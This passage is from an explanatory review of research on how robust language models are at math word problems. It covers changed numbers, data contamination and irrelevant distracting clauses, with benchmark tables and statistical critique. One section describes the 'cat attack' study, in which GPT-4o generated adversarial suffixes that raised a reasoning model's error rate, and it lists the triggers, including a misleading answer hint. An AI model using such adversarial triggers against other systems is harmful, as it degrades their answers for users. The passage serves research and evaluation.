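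Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop in accuracy. If changing the values had no effect, about one in 20 would still show such a drop by chance, so the team also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. After the correction, only the drop for phi-2, a small Microsoft model that fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points, but the drop wasn't significant (p = 0.078) because 100 templates are too few to reliably detect a drop of that size. However, the 19 drops aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same questions. If the original values happen to be easy ones, all the models will look worse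 on the new versions.

The rerun also shows how unstable these scores are. Gemma-2-9b-it lost 3.4 points in the rerun, compared with 7.9 in the original study. Scores on the original questions differed by as much as 22 points between the two studies. Długosz's team suspect that model versions on Hugging Face have changed, or that small details of the prompts differed. The copied rows in the original study's table must account for some of the largest discrepancies.

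### Larger numbers

Accuracy can also fall because the new numbers are harder to calculate with. Mirzadeh and colleagues had to use a somewhat wider range of numbers than GSM8K does to generate enough valid versions. They judged that this did not raise the numbers significantly, and noted that Gemma2-9B and Phi3-Medium could add numbers with up to four digits almost perfectly.

Długosz's team collected every integer in the problem texts and compared the distributions in the original and new versions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The statistic was 0.12 (p < 0.001), which means that, at some cut-off, the share of integers below it is 12 percentage points smaller in the new versions.

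Larger numbers reduce accuracy more for some models than for others. Ivanova and colleagues measured two models' accuracy on bare additions and used it to estimate how often each would get all three calculations right in the template about Sophie's toys. With the template's actual ranges, the estimates were 98.2% for Llama3-8b-instruct and 82.1% for Phi-3.5-mini. With ranges closer to the original values, they were 99.0% and 86.6%. The difference of 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini is close to its total loss of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. However, the estimates for Phi-3.5-mini seem too low, because it could hardly have solved 88% of the original problems if it failed arithmetic this simple one time in seven.

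Długosz's team tested for a large-number effect across all the templates. Their measure of a problem's number load, γ, is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the integers in its text. Sophie's problem contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, and one new version, about Valeria, contains 71, 47, 30 and 238:

γ(Sophie) = 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 ≈ 5.14

γ(Valeria) = 1.85 + 1.67 + 1.48 + 2.38 ≈ 7.38

Each extra digit in a number adds about 1 to the load, γ. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, the estimated odds ratio was 0.77 per unit of γ. The extra load of 2.24 in Valeria's version therefore multiplies the odds of success by 0.77^2.24 ≈ 0.56, which would lower a 50% chance of success to about 36%.

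With γ added to the mixed model, β₁ shows the effect of changing the values when the number load stays the same. The table gives the results for the eight models with a significant drop:

| Model | Drop (points) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio at equal number load | Still significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
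| gemma-7b-it | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-2b | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |

Four of the eight drops are no longer significant, but larger numbers explain less than that count suggests. For Phi-3.5-mini, about half of the effect disappears (on the log scale, where 1 means no effect). For gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, only about a fifth disappears, and those results were already close to the significance threshold. For gemma-2-9b, Llama-3-8B and Mathstral, larger numbers explain almost none of the effect.

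The measure is also crude. It omits fractions, decimals and numbers written as words, and it does not depend on which operations use the numbers, so adding 30 and multiplying by 30 count the same.

### Five prompt formats

To find out why the eight models did worse, Długosz's team rewrote the prompt's eight worked examples in four ways. One version only reworded the solutions. Another divided each solution into parts headed "Given", "To find" and "Solution", so that the model had to list every quantity before using it. The other two gave the solutions as short Python programs, so that a computer did the arithmetic, and one of these also used the same three parts.

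The table gives accuracy in percent on the original problems, then on the new versions:

| Model | Standard prompt | Reworded | With headings | Code | Code with headings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phi-2 | 60.0 / 39.7 | 45.0 / 37.0 | 63.0 / 46.0 | 63.0 / 66.6 | 66.0 / 63.8 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 / 12.0 | 21.0 / 10.9 | 12.0 / 14.5 | 14.0 / 13.4 | 16.0 / 13.4 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 / 61.1 | 67.0 / 61.5 | 72.0 / 71.2 | 68.0 / 65.8 | 68.0 / 67.9 |
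| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82.0 / 75.1 | 73.0 / 68.7 | 78.0 / 77.7 | 75.0 / 78.9 | 78.0 / 79.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 / 47.4 | 21.0 / 16.6 | 16.0 / 13.2 | 48.0 / 55.1 | 49.0 / 49.9 |

The evidence that arithmetic errors explain the lower accuracy on the new versions is most convincing for phi-2. When it wrote programs, its accuracy on the new versions rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, while its accuracy on the originals hardly changed. It could evidently plan most of these solutions but not calculate them. Blank answers may account for part of its 20-point drop under the standard prompt, the only format in which it left many, but it still lost 17 points in the format with headings.

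**Variable binding.** The drop in gemma-2b's accuracy on the new versions persisted when the team reworded the examples and disappeared when they added headings. They suggest that the model has trouble keeping track of which value belongs to which object, and that writing a list of quantities helps. The scores support this only weakly. The headings raised accuracy on the new versions by less than 4 percentage points over the reworded prompt, and the gap closed mostly because accuracy on the originals fell from 21% to 12%.

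**Learnt patterns.** Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral had a significant drop only with the standard prompt, and larger numbers had no significant effect on either model under that prompt. By elimination, the team conclude that these two models were reproducing patterns from their training data. However, the two still lost 5.5 and 4.3 points under the reworded prompt. Those drops were not significant, but that does not show there was no effect.

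**Format interference.** Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell sharply with the two new ordinary-language formats, and many of its answers were empty. The team compare this to a person who tries to do two tasks at once and fails at both. Such interference may explain why unfamiliar formats lower the model's accuracy, but it doesn't explain why new values lowered accuracy by 7.6 points in the familiar format.

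Długosz's team present these profiles as hypotheses to check against measurements inside the networks. Some differences may only reflect which formats were common in a model's training data. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and none is recent. The study also leaves out irrelevant clauses, so the doubts it raises about changed values don't apply to the NoOp results.

### Numbers from one digit to seven

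Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether larger numbers cause only calculation errors, in which case it would make sense to set their effect aside when judging how well a model reasons. They took 100 GSM8K problems that have only one- and two-digit whole numbers and need no division, and generated 50 new versions of each problem at each of six levels. Level 1 keeps the same number of digits. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each further level is ten times larger, up to 10 million at level 6. Where a solution ends in a multiplication, they enlarged only one side of it to keep the answer manageable.

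To separate reasoning errors from arithmetic errors, they had GPT-4o turn each wrong solution into a Python program that follows the same reasoning, including its mistakes. If the program gives the right answer, the plan was sound and the error was in calculating or copying a number. Otherwise, they counted it as a logical error. In the 2026 rerun, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 made both kinds of error on the problem about Valeria's toys. It added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, then subtracted the 238 toys from that sum, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. A program with the same plan would print −90, so the answer counts as a logical error. In a manual check of 200 solutions, the method was right on 197.

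The table gives error rates in percent:

| Model | Logical, original values | Logical, level 1 | Logical, level 6 | Non-logical, level 1 | Non-logical, level 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| WizardMath 7B v1.1 | 7 | 8.1 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
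| o3-mini | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Calculation errors rose most, as expected, but the small models also made more logical errors, although the plan was the same at every level. Much of the increase came early, with WizardMath's logical errors rising from 8.1% to 14.0% once the numbers reached three digits. So when Długosz's team control for number load, they may be removing some planning errors along with the arithmetic ones.

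The cause is unclear. Shrestha and colleagues suppose that large numbers were rare in training, since about 95% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000. Large numbers also make the stories absurd, which might lead a model to interpret them differently. In one, Judy teaches 3,124,213 dance classes every weekday. The models could still produce the right plan in some attempts. When the researchers sampled 48 solutions per problem from four of the smaller models, at least one solution had sound logic nearly as often at level 6 as at level 1.

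Arithmetic may also be harder inside a story than on its own. When the researchers took calculations models had got wrong in their solutions and posed them as bare sums, Llama 3.2 3B repeated only 3 of its 72 level 1 errors. Retesting only the failures tends to show improvement, because it leaves out sums the model got right the first time but might get wrong on a second attempt. Still, the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on tests of bare arithmetic, such as the one Mirzadeh and colleagues used to defend their number ranges.

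Number size hardly affected how often the two strongest models in the study made logical errors. GPT-4o's logical error rate was 5.3% with seven-digit numbers. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, made 4 to 6 logical errors per 100 problems at every level and almost no other errors. Its solutions grew from an average of 253 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the original problems to 580 at level 6.

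Level 1 also tests for data contamination, because the numbers change but stay the same size. Gemma 2 2B's logical error rate was 6 percentage points higher on these versions than on the originals, and Mistral 7B's was 4 points higher. The rate rose by about 1 point for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B and fell by about 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini. As with GSM-Symbolic, the number of original problems is small. An error rate of 18% on 100 problems has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so even Gemma's gap could be chance.

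### Competition problems

A better check for contamination compares problems that models have probably trained on with similar ones that they probably haven't. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) could do this because it used both the training set and the test set of MATH, a dataset of American high-school competition problems. Developers freely train models on the training set but are not supposed to train them on the test set.

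Twelve PhD students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems, 164 from the training set and 115 from the test set. In the version called MATH-P-Simple, the same method still solves each problem but the answer is different. Most of these changes are to numbers, but some are of other kinds, such as asking for a related quantity, so MATH-P-Simple doesn't test only instantiation shifts.

Across the 18 models, accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points on problems from the training set and by 0.1 points on problems from the test set. If the changed problems were simply harder, both halves should have suffered. The clearest case is MetaMath-13B:

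| Source of the problem | Original | Changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training set | 32.3% | 7.3% |
| Test set | 5.2% | 7.8% |

After the problems were changed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on training problems and rose slightly on test problems, from 24.4% to 26.1%. It still scored higher on changed training problems than on changed test problems, so either the training problems are easier or training on the originals helped the model solve the changed versions.

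Contamination doesn't fully explain the drops. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost 5 to 7 points on the 115 problems from the test set, though that is only six to eight answers. The reasoning models of the time lost little or nothing overall. OpenAI's o1-mini went from 94.3% to 95.0%, and o1-preview scored 87.8% on both versions. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier study, whose best model was GPT-4, found relative drops of 58% to 80% after changing the values in MATH problems. They take the much smaller gaps in newer models as a sign of progress.

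The same models did much worse when a small edit made the original method useless. On a second set of 279 rewritten problems, o1-mini scored 78.5%. Some of the loss is because these problems are harder, but Huang and colleagues also read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% of them to memorisation, such as applying the original method without checking that it still worked. In one edited problem, three of ten people at a round table give talks in a set order, and the solver has to find the probability that the second speaker sits directly between the first and third. The answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ignored the order and gave 1/12, the answer to the original problem, which required only that the three sit together.

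## Experiments that vary the distracting clause

The clause about smaller kiwis changes several features of the problem at once, and the GSM-NoOp results don't show which one causes the errors. Researchers have varied such features separately, either by building sentences from templates or by generating whole problems from a graph.

### Topic, names and numbers

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first such study on GSM8K problems. Its dataset, GSM-IC, adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem. In one problem, Jeanne wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. She has 5 tickets, and the solver must find how many more she needs (8). The added sentence might be that Jeanne's neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day.

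A program varies the distracting sentence in three ways. The sentence can be on topic, like the bus ride, or off topic, like a remark about someone's shoe size. It can mention a person linked to the story, such as Jeanne's neighbour, or someone unrelated to it, such as Ada. Its number can be within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or solution, or far outside that range, such as 5,000. Combining these options turned 100 seed problems into 58,052, and Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the added sentences left the answers unchanged.

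They tested a sample of 4,000 on two OpenAI models, code-davinci-002 (a version of Codex) and text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5). Some prompts asked for an ordinary chain of thought and others for a Python program. A third type, called least-to-most, asked the model to break the problem into smaller questions first. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the first figure in each pair for the option that resembles the problem more closely:

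| Model and prompt | No added sentence | On / off topic | Linked person / stranger | Similar / distant number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, chain of thought | 95.0 | 63.1 / 80.7 | 68.3 / 76.6 | 70.2 / 74.6 |
| Codex, least-to-most | 94.0 | 70.8 / 83.4 | 77.0 / 78.2 | 77.2 / 77.8 |
| Codex, program | 83.0 | 44.1 / 63.5 | 50.7 / 58.4 | 54.3 / 54.5 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 80.0 | 63.3 / 72.9 | 68.7 / 68.1 | 67.2 / 69.6 |
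| GPT-3.5, least-to-most | 81.0 | 75.4 / 76.9 | 75.6 / 76.8 | 75.3 / 77.2 |

Topic had the largest effect. Averaged over the five rows, accuracy was 12 points lower with on-topic sentences than with off-topic ones. Changing the person made a difference of under 4 points, and changing the size of the number made a difference of about 2 points. An implausible number evidently did little to help these models identify a sentence as irrelevant.

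Even off-topic sentences seem to lower accuracy, since Codex scored 80.7% with them and 95.0% without any added sentence. But that gap probably overstates the harm. Shi and colleagues chose seed problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Codex solved 95% of these with a chain of thought but only 60.3% of ordinary GSM8K problems. It must have only narrowly solved some of the chosen problems, and almost any change to the text could make it fail on those. Comparisons between kinds of added sentence are more reliable because they all use altered versions of the chosen problems.

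A distracting sentence can also cause an error when the model doesn't use the number in it. In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. With the least-to-most prompt, the model applied the 10 months to Maria and answered $960. With the ordinary chain of thought, it didn't use the 10 but left out the fact that each bar lasts two months, and answered 8 × 12 = $96. Counting how often a model uses the irrelevant number would therefore miss some of the errors the added sentence causes.

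### Votes, instructions and worked examples

Shi and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to add an instruction to the prompt: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Another was to put a distractor in the prompt's worked example and ignore it in the solution. The last was self-consistency, which samples 20 solutions and takes the most common answer. The table gives Codex's accuracy on the 4,000 problems, in percent:

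| Prompt | No remedy | Instruction | Example with a distractor | Vote of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 72.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 88.1 |
| Least-to-most | 77.5 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 93.4 |
| Program | 54.4 | 56.7 | 62.2 | 74.6 |

With a chain of thought, the instruction recovered about 5 of the 23 points Codex had lost. If the model had used the sentence mainly because it assumed that everything in a problem must matter, telling it that it could ignore things should have helped more. Worked examples with distractors added 3 to 8 points, but similar examples did not help the four models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested on NoOp clauses.

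Voting over 20 sampled solutions helped most. With chain-of-thought prompting, it raised Codex's accuracy on the original problems only from 95% to 96%, so nearly all of the gain came from handling distractors better. With the distractor present, at least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the problems, so Codex could solve them but didn't do so reliably.

Shi and colleagues also counted how many seed problems a model solved no matter which sentence they added. Codex did this for only 6% of the problems with chain-of-thought prompting and 18% with least-to-most prompting. Even an accurate solver would score low on this measure. There were about 40 versions of each problem, and a solver that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 40 right only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13).

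Both models predate GPT-4, and strong models now do well on GSM-IC. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, kept high accuracy on GSM-IC however long they reasoned.

### Distractors that are irrelevant by construction

Shi and colleagues had to check by hand that their sentences were irrelevant, and they added only one at a time. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoid both limits by starting from the solution. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, builds each problem in four steps:

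1. A program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second quantity depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop.
2. The program picks out the solution path, the chain of quantities that leads to the answer. The length of the path sets the depth of the problem.
3. It adds distractor nodes off the path. Arrows may run from the path to a distractor but never from a distractor back to the path.
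4. It turns every node into a sentence with the help of templates, shuffles the distractors in among the other sentences, and asks for the last quantity on the path.

One of their examples is small enough to work by hand. It concerns the numbers of shops in various places:

A = 3 (T&T Supermarkets on the Arts Campus)

B = A + 1 (Zion Markets in the Science Park)

C = 4 × B (Meat Markets on the Arts Campus)

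D = A + B + C (Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus)

E = 4 (T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus)

The problem is to find C. To keep numbers small, GSM-DC uses arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5. B = 3 + 1 = 4, and C = 4 × 4 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is 1.

The solution path is A → B → C. D depends on all three of these quantities, but none of them depends on D or E, so changing E from 4 to 2 would not affect C. Each sentence simply defines a quantity, which leaves no ambiguity like that of a problem about loaves set aside for donation, where a reader might wonder whether the loaves should count towards a bill.

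A program then checks the model's written steps. **Path accuracy** is the share of solutions that use every quantity on the path and no others. **Step accuracy** also requires every calculation to be right. A solution that gives A = 3, B = 4 and C = 4 × 4 = 2 has the right path but a wrong calculation. One that works out D before giving C = 1 has the right answer but the wrong path. Both measures are strict because a model can fail by mentioning an irrelevant quantity that doesn't change its answer. Scores based on final answers are more lenient, partly because a random guess between 0 and 4 is right a fifth of the time.

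### More distractors and longer solutions

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems that had 1 to 15 distractors and took two to five steps to solve, with 100 problems for each combination. All six models did worse as the number of distractors grew. On five-step problems, step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15 for xAI's Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

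Both models failed most five-step problems with just one distractor, so distractors can't be the only problem. The unfamiliar arithmetic also causes some of the errors. In one solution, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when the answer modulo 5 is 4. Fifteen extra sentences also make a problem much longer, so length could explain part of the decline.

Yang and colleagues report that distractors do more harm in deeper problems. They describe the error rate E as a power of the number of distractors m:

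E ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, the reported δ is about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. The second value doesn't fit the accuracy figures. With δ = 0.49, going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49 ≈ 3.8. Grok's error rate on five-step problems started at 57%, so it would exceed 200%. It actually rose to 81%, which implies a δ of about 0.13. The fall in accuracy is clear, but these δ values are weak evidence that sensitivity to distractors grows with the number of steps.

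Deeper problems would also produce more errors if the risk at each step stayed the same. A model with a 10% chance of going wrong at each step would complete two steps correctly 81% of the time and five steps 59% of the time.

### Wrong paths, wrong arithmetic and training

Because commercial models may have met similar distractors in training, Yang and colleagues also trained a model themselves. They took Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and trained copies of it on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. The training sets differed in their distractors. For two-step problems, "light" meant at most two distractors and "hard" meant five or more, with lower limits for longer problems. The table gives step accuracy in percent:

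| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, none in test | Up to 15 steps, some in test | 16–22 steps, none in test | 16–22 steps, some in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

The copy trained without distractors lost 46 points when the test included them, while the copy trained on hard distractors lost 4. This result directly supports the suggestion by Mirzadeh and colleagues that models learn to use everything in a problem because everything in their training problems was relevant. The evidence comes from a very small model and artificial problems, but the training data is known, which is rarely true of commercial models.

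The differences between the kinds of training set are harder to interpret. Training on the light set lowered accuracy on problems without distractors by 15 points compared with training on no distractors. Yet the light set's problems of 11 to 15 steps contained no distractors, so something besides distractors may differ between these training sets or runs. Every copy, including those trained on distractors, did badly on solutions longer than those it had trained on.

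The step-by-step checks separate errors of planning from errors of calculation. On test problems of up to 15 steps with distractors:

| Distractors in training | Wrong path | Right path, wrong arithmetic | All correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.7% | 5.4% | 35.9% |
| Mixed | 25.3% | 1.5% | 73.2% |

Most failures came from choosing the wrong quantities, which is consistent with the subtraction of the five small kiwis. Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors also disrupt arithmetic, because the copy trained without distractors made more calculation errors even when it followed the correct reasoning path. This evidence is indirect because it compares copies trained on different data, both tested on problems with distractors. Comparing one model's arithmetic with and without distractors would be a more direct test.

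They also tried to catch wrong steps while the model was still writing. The model generates several versions of the next step, a second model, called a process reward model, scores them, and the search continues from the best ones. On problems of 16 to 22 steps, this raised step accuracy by 2.6 to 6.29 percentage points. The largest gain was for the copy trained on medium distractors, which went from 7.23% to 13.52%. The copy trained on hard distractors remained the best, rising from 18.57% to 24.17%.

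Some of the reward model's training labels may be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' example of a faulty solution, their checking program rejects a correct calculation of the number of muscle cells in the vocal cords. It treats that number as irrelevant, although the answer depends on it.

### When a distractor misleads

Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, asked whether models use shortcuts to choose which fact to use at each step of a solution. They designed three kinds of distractor, each matching a likely shortcut. The first mentions a name from the question, such as a fact about Judy's mother when the question is about Judy's apples. The second comes at the very start of the problem. The third contains the word "not", which the researchers expected models to avoid.

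They added these to GSM8K problems and recorded how often each model used the distractor in its solution, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary distractor | Name from the question | At the start | With "not" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2 | 18.4 | 57.9 | 19.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 43.2 | 69.7 | 50.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4 | 21.1 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 21.1 |

In all four models, giving the distractor a name from the rest of the problem increased its use far more than putting it at the start did. Adding the word "not" made Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 use it much less, as the researchers expected. Putting the distractor at the start made little difference, except perhaps for Llama-2. The other three models used it only 1.3 percentage points more often, which seems to be one problem in a test of about 76. These figures measure how often a model used the distractor,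 which doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. For example, a model can mention Judy's mother and still give the correct number of apples for Judy.

The name effect also depends on the type of problem. On artificial problems written to a fixed pattern, GPT-3.5 used distractors with a shared name less often than ordinary ones (15% against 21%), and it used the distractor at the start most often (49%). GPT-4 almost never used any distractor on these problems.

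A second experiment tested when in a solution these shortcuts matter. Consider this problem:

- Peggy owns 5 apples.
- Walter owns 2 more than Peggy does.
- Judy's mother owns 3 fewer than Peggy does.
- Judy owns 2 more than Walter does.

The question is how many apples Judy has. The shortest solution goes from Peggy (5 apples) to Walter (7) to Judy (9). After the first step, the fact about Walter and the fact about Judy's mother both look usable, because both mention Peggy. Only a solver that looks ahead can tell that, of the two, only the fact about Walter helps find Judy's total.

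Aoki and colleagues wrote longer problems of this kind, with five steps and a matching distractor for each step. They gave each model the correct solution up to some step and recorded whether it chose the right fact or the distractor next. Random choice would pick the distractor half the time. Models usually picked it more often than that when many steps remained, and less often as they got closer to the answer. The trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

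Their explanation is that a model can look only a few steps ahead and falls back on cues such as a shared name when the answer is further away. If so, a distractor should do the most harm when it competes with an early step of a long solution. The kiwi problem is too short for this to be the full explanation, however, because only the final addition remains once the model has worked out Sunday's total.

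### Kinds of on-topic clause

Within on-topic clauses, the most harmful ones seem to describe the right kind of object but the wrong owner. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *DAGGER*, added three kinds of distractor to word problems in Bangla. With Janet's ducks, they would look like this:

| Kind of distractor | Example | Error rate across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same object, different owner | Janet's sister collects 12 eggs a day | 46–94% |
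| Another property of the same object | Each egg weighs 60 grams | 24–81% |
| Event with no effect | Janet planned to give away six eggs but kept them | 27–86% |

The sister's eggs are easy to confuse with Janet's because they have the same unit and would fit into the same calculation, whereas an egg's weight would not fit. This agrees with the findings on Judy's mother and, less strongly, with those on Jeanne's neighbour.

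The error rates include problems that the models would have failed anyway, and some of these models were already weak in Bangla. The altered problems also contained 2.7 distractors on average, so the losses don't measure the effect of a single clause. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Two reasoning models from the same developer, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, lost 14 to 20 points, although they wrote far longer solutions.

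Distractors also lowered the accuracy of larger models from 2025 in Bangla. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that adding two on-topic distractors, each with one number, reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 20%.

### Off-topic sentences and reasoning models

Off-topic sentences have attracted more publicity, largely because of one about cats. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used GPT-4o to invent additions to math problems that made DeepSeek V3 answer wrongly, and then tried the successful ones on DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. They checked by hand the altered problems that R1 got wrong, and found that only 60% still meant the same as the originals. From these they took three additions that could follow any problem:

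- advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives"
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

On 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. The cat sentence on its own did not raise the rate, while the advice about saving multiplied it by 1.7 and the question about 175 doubled it. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* nevertheless reported that simple phrases like the one about cats tripled error rates. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the cat sentence multiplied errors by 1.24.

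The tripling comes from counting a problem as failed if any of the three additions produced a wrong answer. That gives the model three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, and errors are independent, three attempts with no distractor at all would produce at least one error in

1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%

of problems. Real errors are not independent, since a model tends to fail the same hard problems repeatedly, so chance probably explains less than this. Still, the combined figure is poor evidence that irrelevant sentences confuse R1.

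The question about 175 is irrelevant, but it also suggests an answer, and a person might take that hint too. In a geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1 ran into contradictions, wrote that the problem "suggests the answer could be around 175", and gave 175.

On-topic clauses appear to do much more harm to reasoning models than off-topic ones. OpenAI's o1-preview lost 17.5 points on GSM-NoOp and Qwen3-8B lost 14 to 18 points on the Bangla problems, while R1 lost at most about 3 points to the three additions combined. These results come from different models and problems, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. But on-topic sentences also did more harm in GSM-IC, which tested the same models on both kinds.

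Off-topic text can still lower accuracy if it resembles a way of finding the answer. Gema and colleagues asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and inserted up to five distractors. The answer was always 2. Some distractors were mathematical, such as statements about probability, and others were snippets of Python code. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was almost always right when it answered with little or no reasoning. With more room to reason, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematical distractors and to about 80% with the code. In its written reasoning, it considered the simple answer but then returned to the distractors and tried to use all the information.

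Longer reasoning did not have this effect on every model. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the mathematical distractors and improved with more reasoning when the distractors were code. DeepSeek R1 scored about 70% on its shortest attempts at problems with five mathematical distractors and 30% on its longest. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a model may write more on attempts that are already going wrong. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's accuracy did not fall in this way.

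*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with the same mathematical distractors and measured its attention, the weight a network gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes. The model gave far more attention to the distractors when its answer was wrong than when it was right. This too is a correlation, and a model has to give a sentence some attention to judge it irrelevant.

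In one test by Gema and colleagues, extra distractors improved o3's accuracy when the researchers controlled its reasoning effort. The test used trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One began like the birthday paradox, giving the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution instead of answering "1". The extra distractors apparently helped by making the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

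## Audits of whether the added clause is irrelevant

A neighbour's bus ride is clearly irrelevant to how many fairground tickets Jeanne needs, but some clauses in GSM-NoOp are less clear-cut. Critics argue that many of these are ambiguous, and that a model that uses them interprets the question reasonably, though not as the researchers intended. If so, part of the drop in accuracy is due to ambiguous questions rather than faulty reasoning.

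### The argument from ordinary conversation

The objection goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation normally cooperate. Listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as they need to know. They use these expectations to infer meanings beyond the words. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out that the same expectations cause misunderstandings when speaker and listener start from different assumptions. After Grice, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson built a theory on relevance. Its central presumption, according to *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), is that whatever a speaker deliberately communicates is worth the listener's effort to process. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small therefore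 implies that their size matters. The listener looks for a reason, and the easiest one to find is that small kiwis don't count.

*The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post from the same month as the GSM-Symbolic paper, argues that the added clause in the kiwi problem would seem relevant in ordinary conversation. If a well-meaning friend asked the question in a pub, the blogger would assume that the five small kiwis mattered, perhaps because a proper kiwi has to be a certain size. The blogger says that people learn to suspect a trick only through years of schooling. When the blogger gave ChatGPT the problem with a warning that test questions can contain irrelevant information intended to mislead, it answered 190. This was one attempt at one problem, and the post reports no attempt without the warning. The warning also told the model to look for something to ignore, which goes beyond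 explaining the rules of the test.

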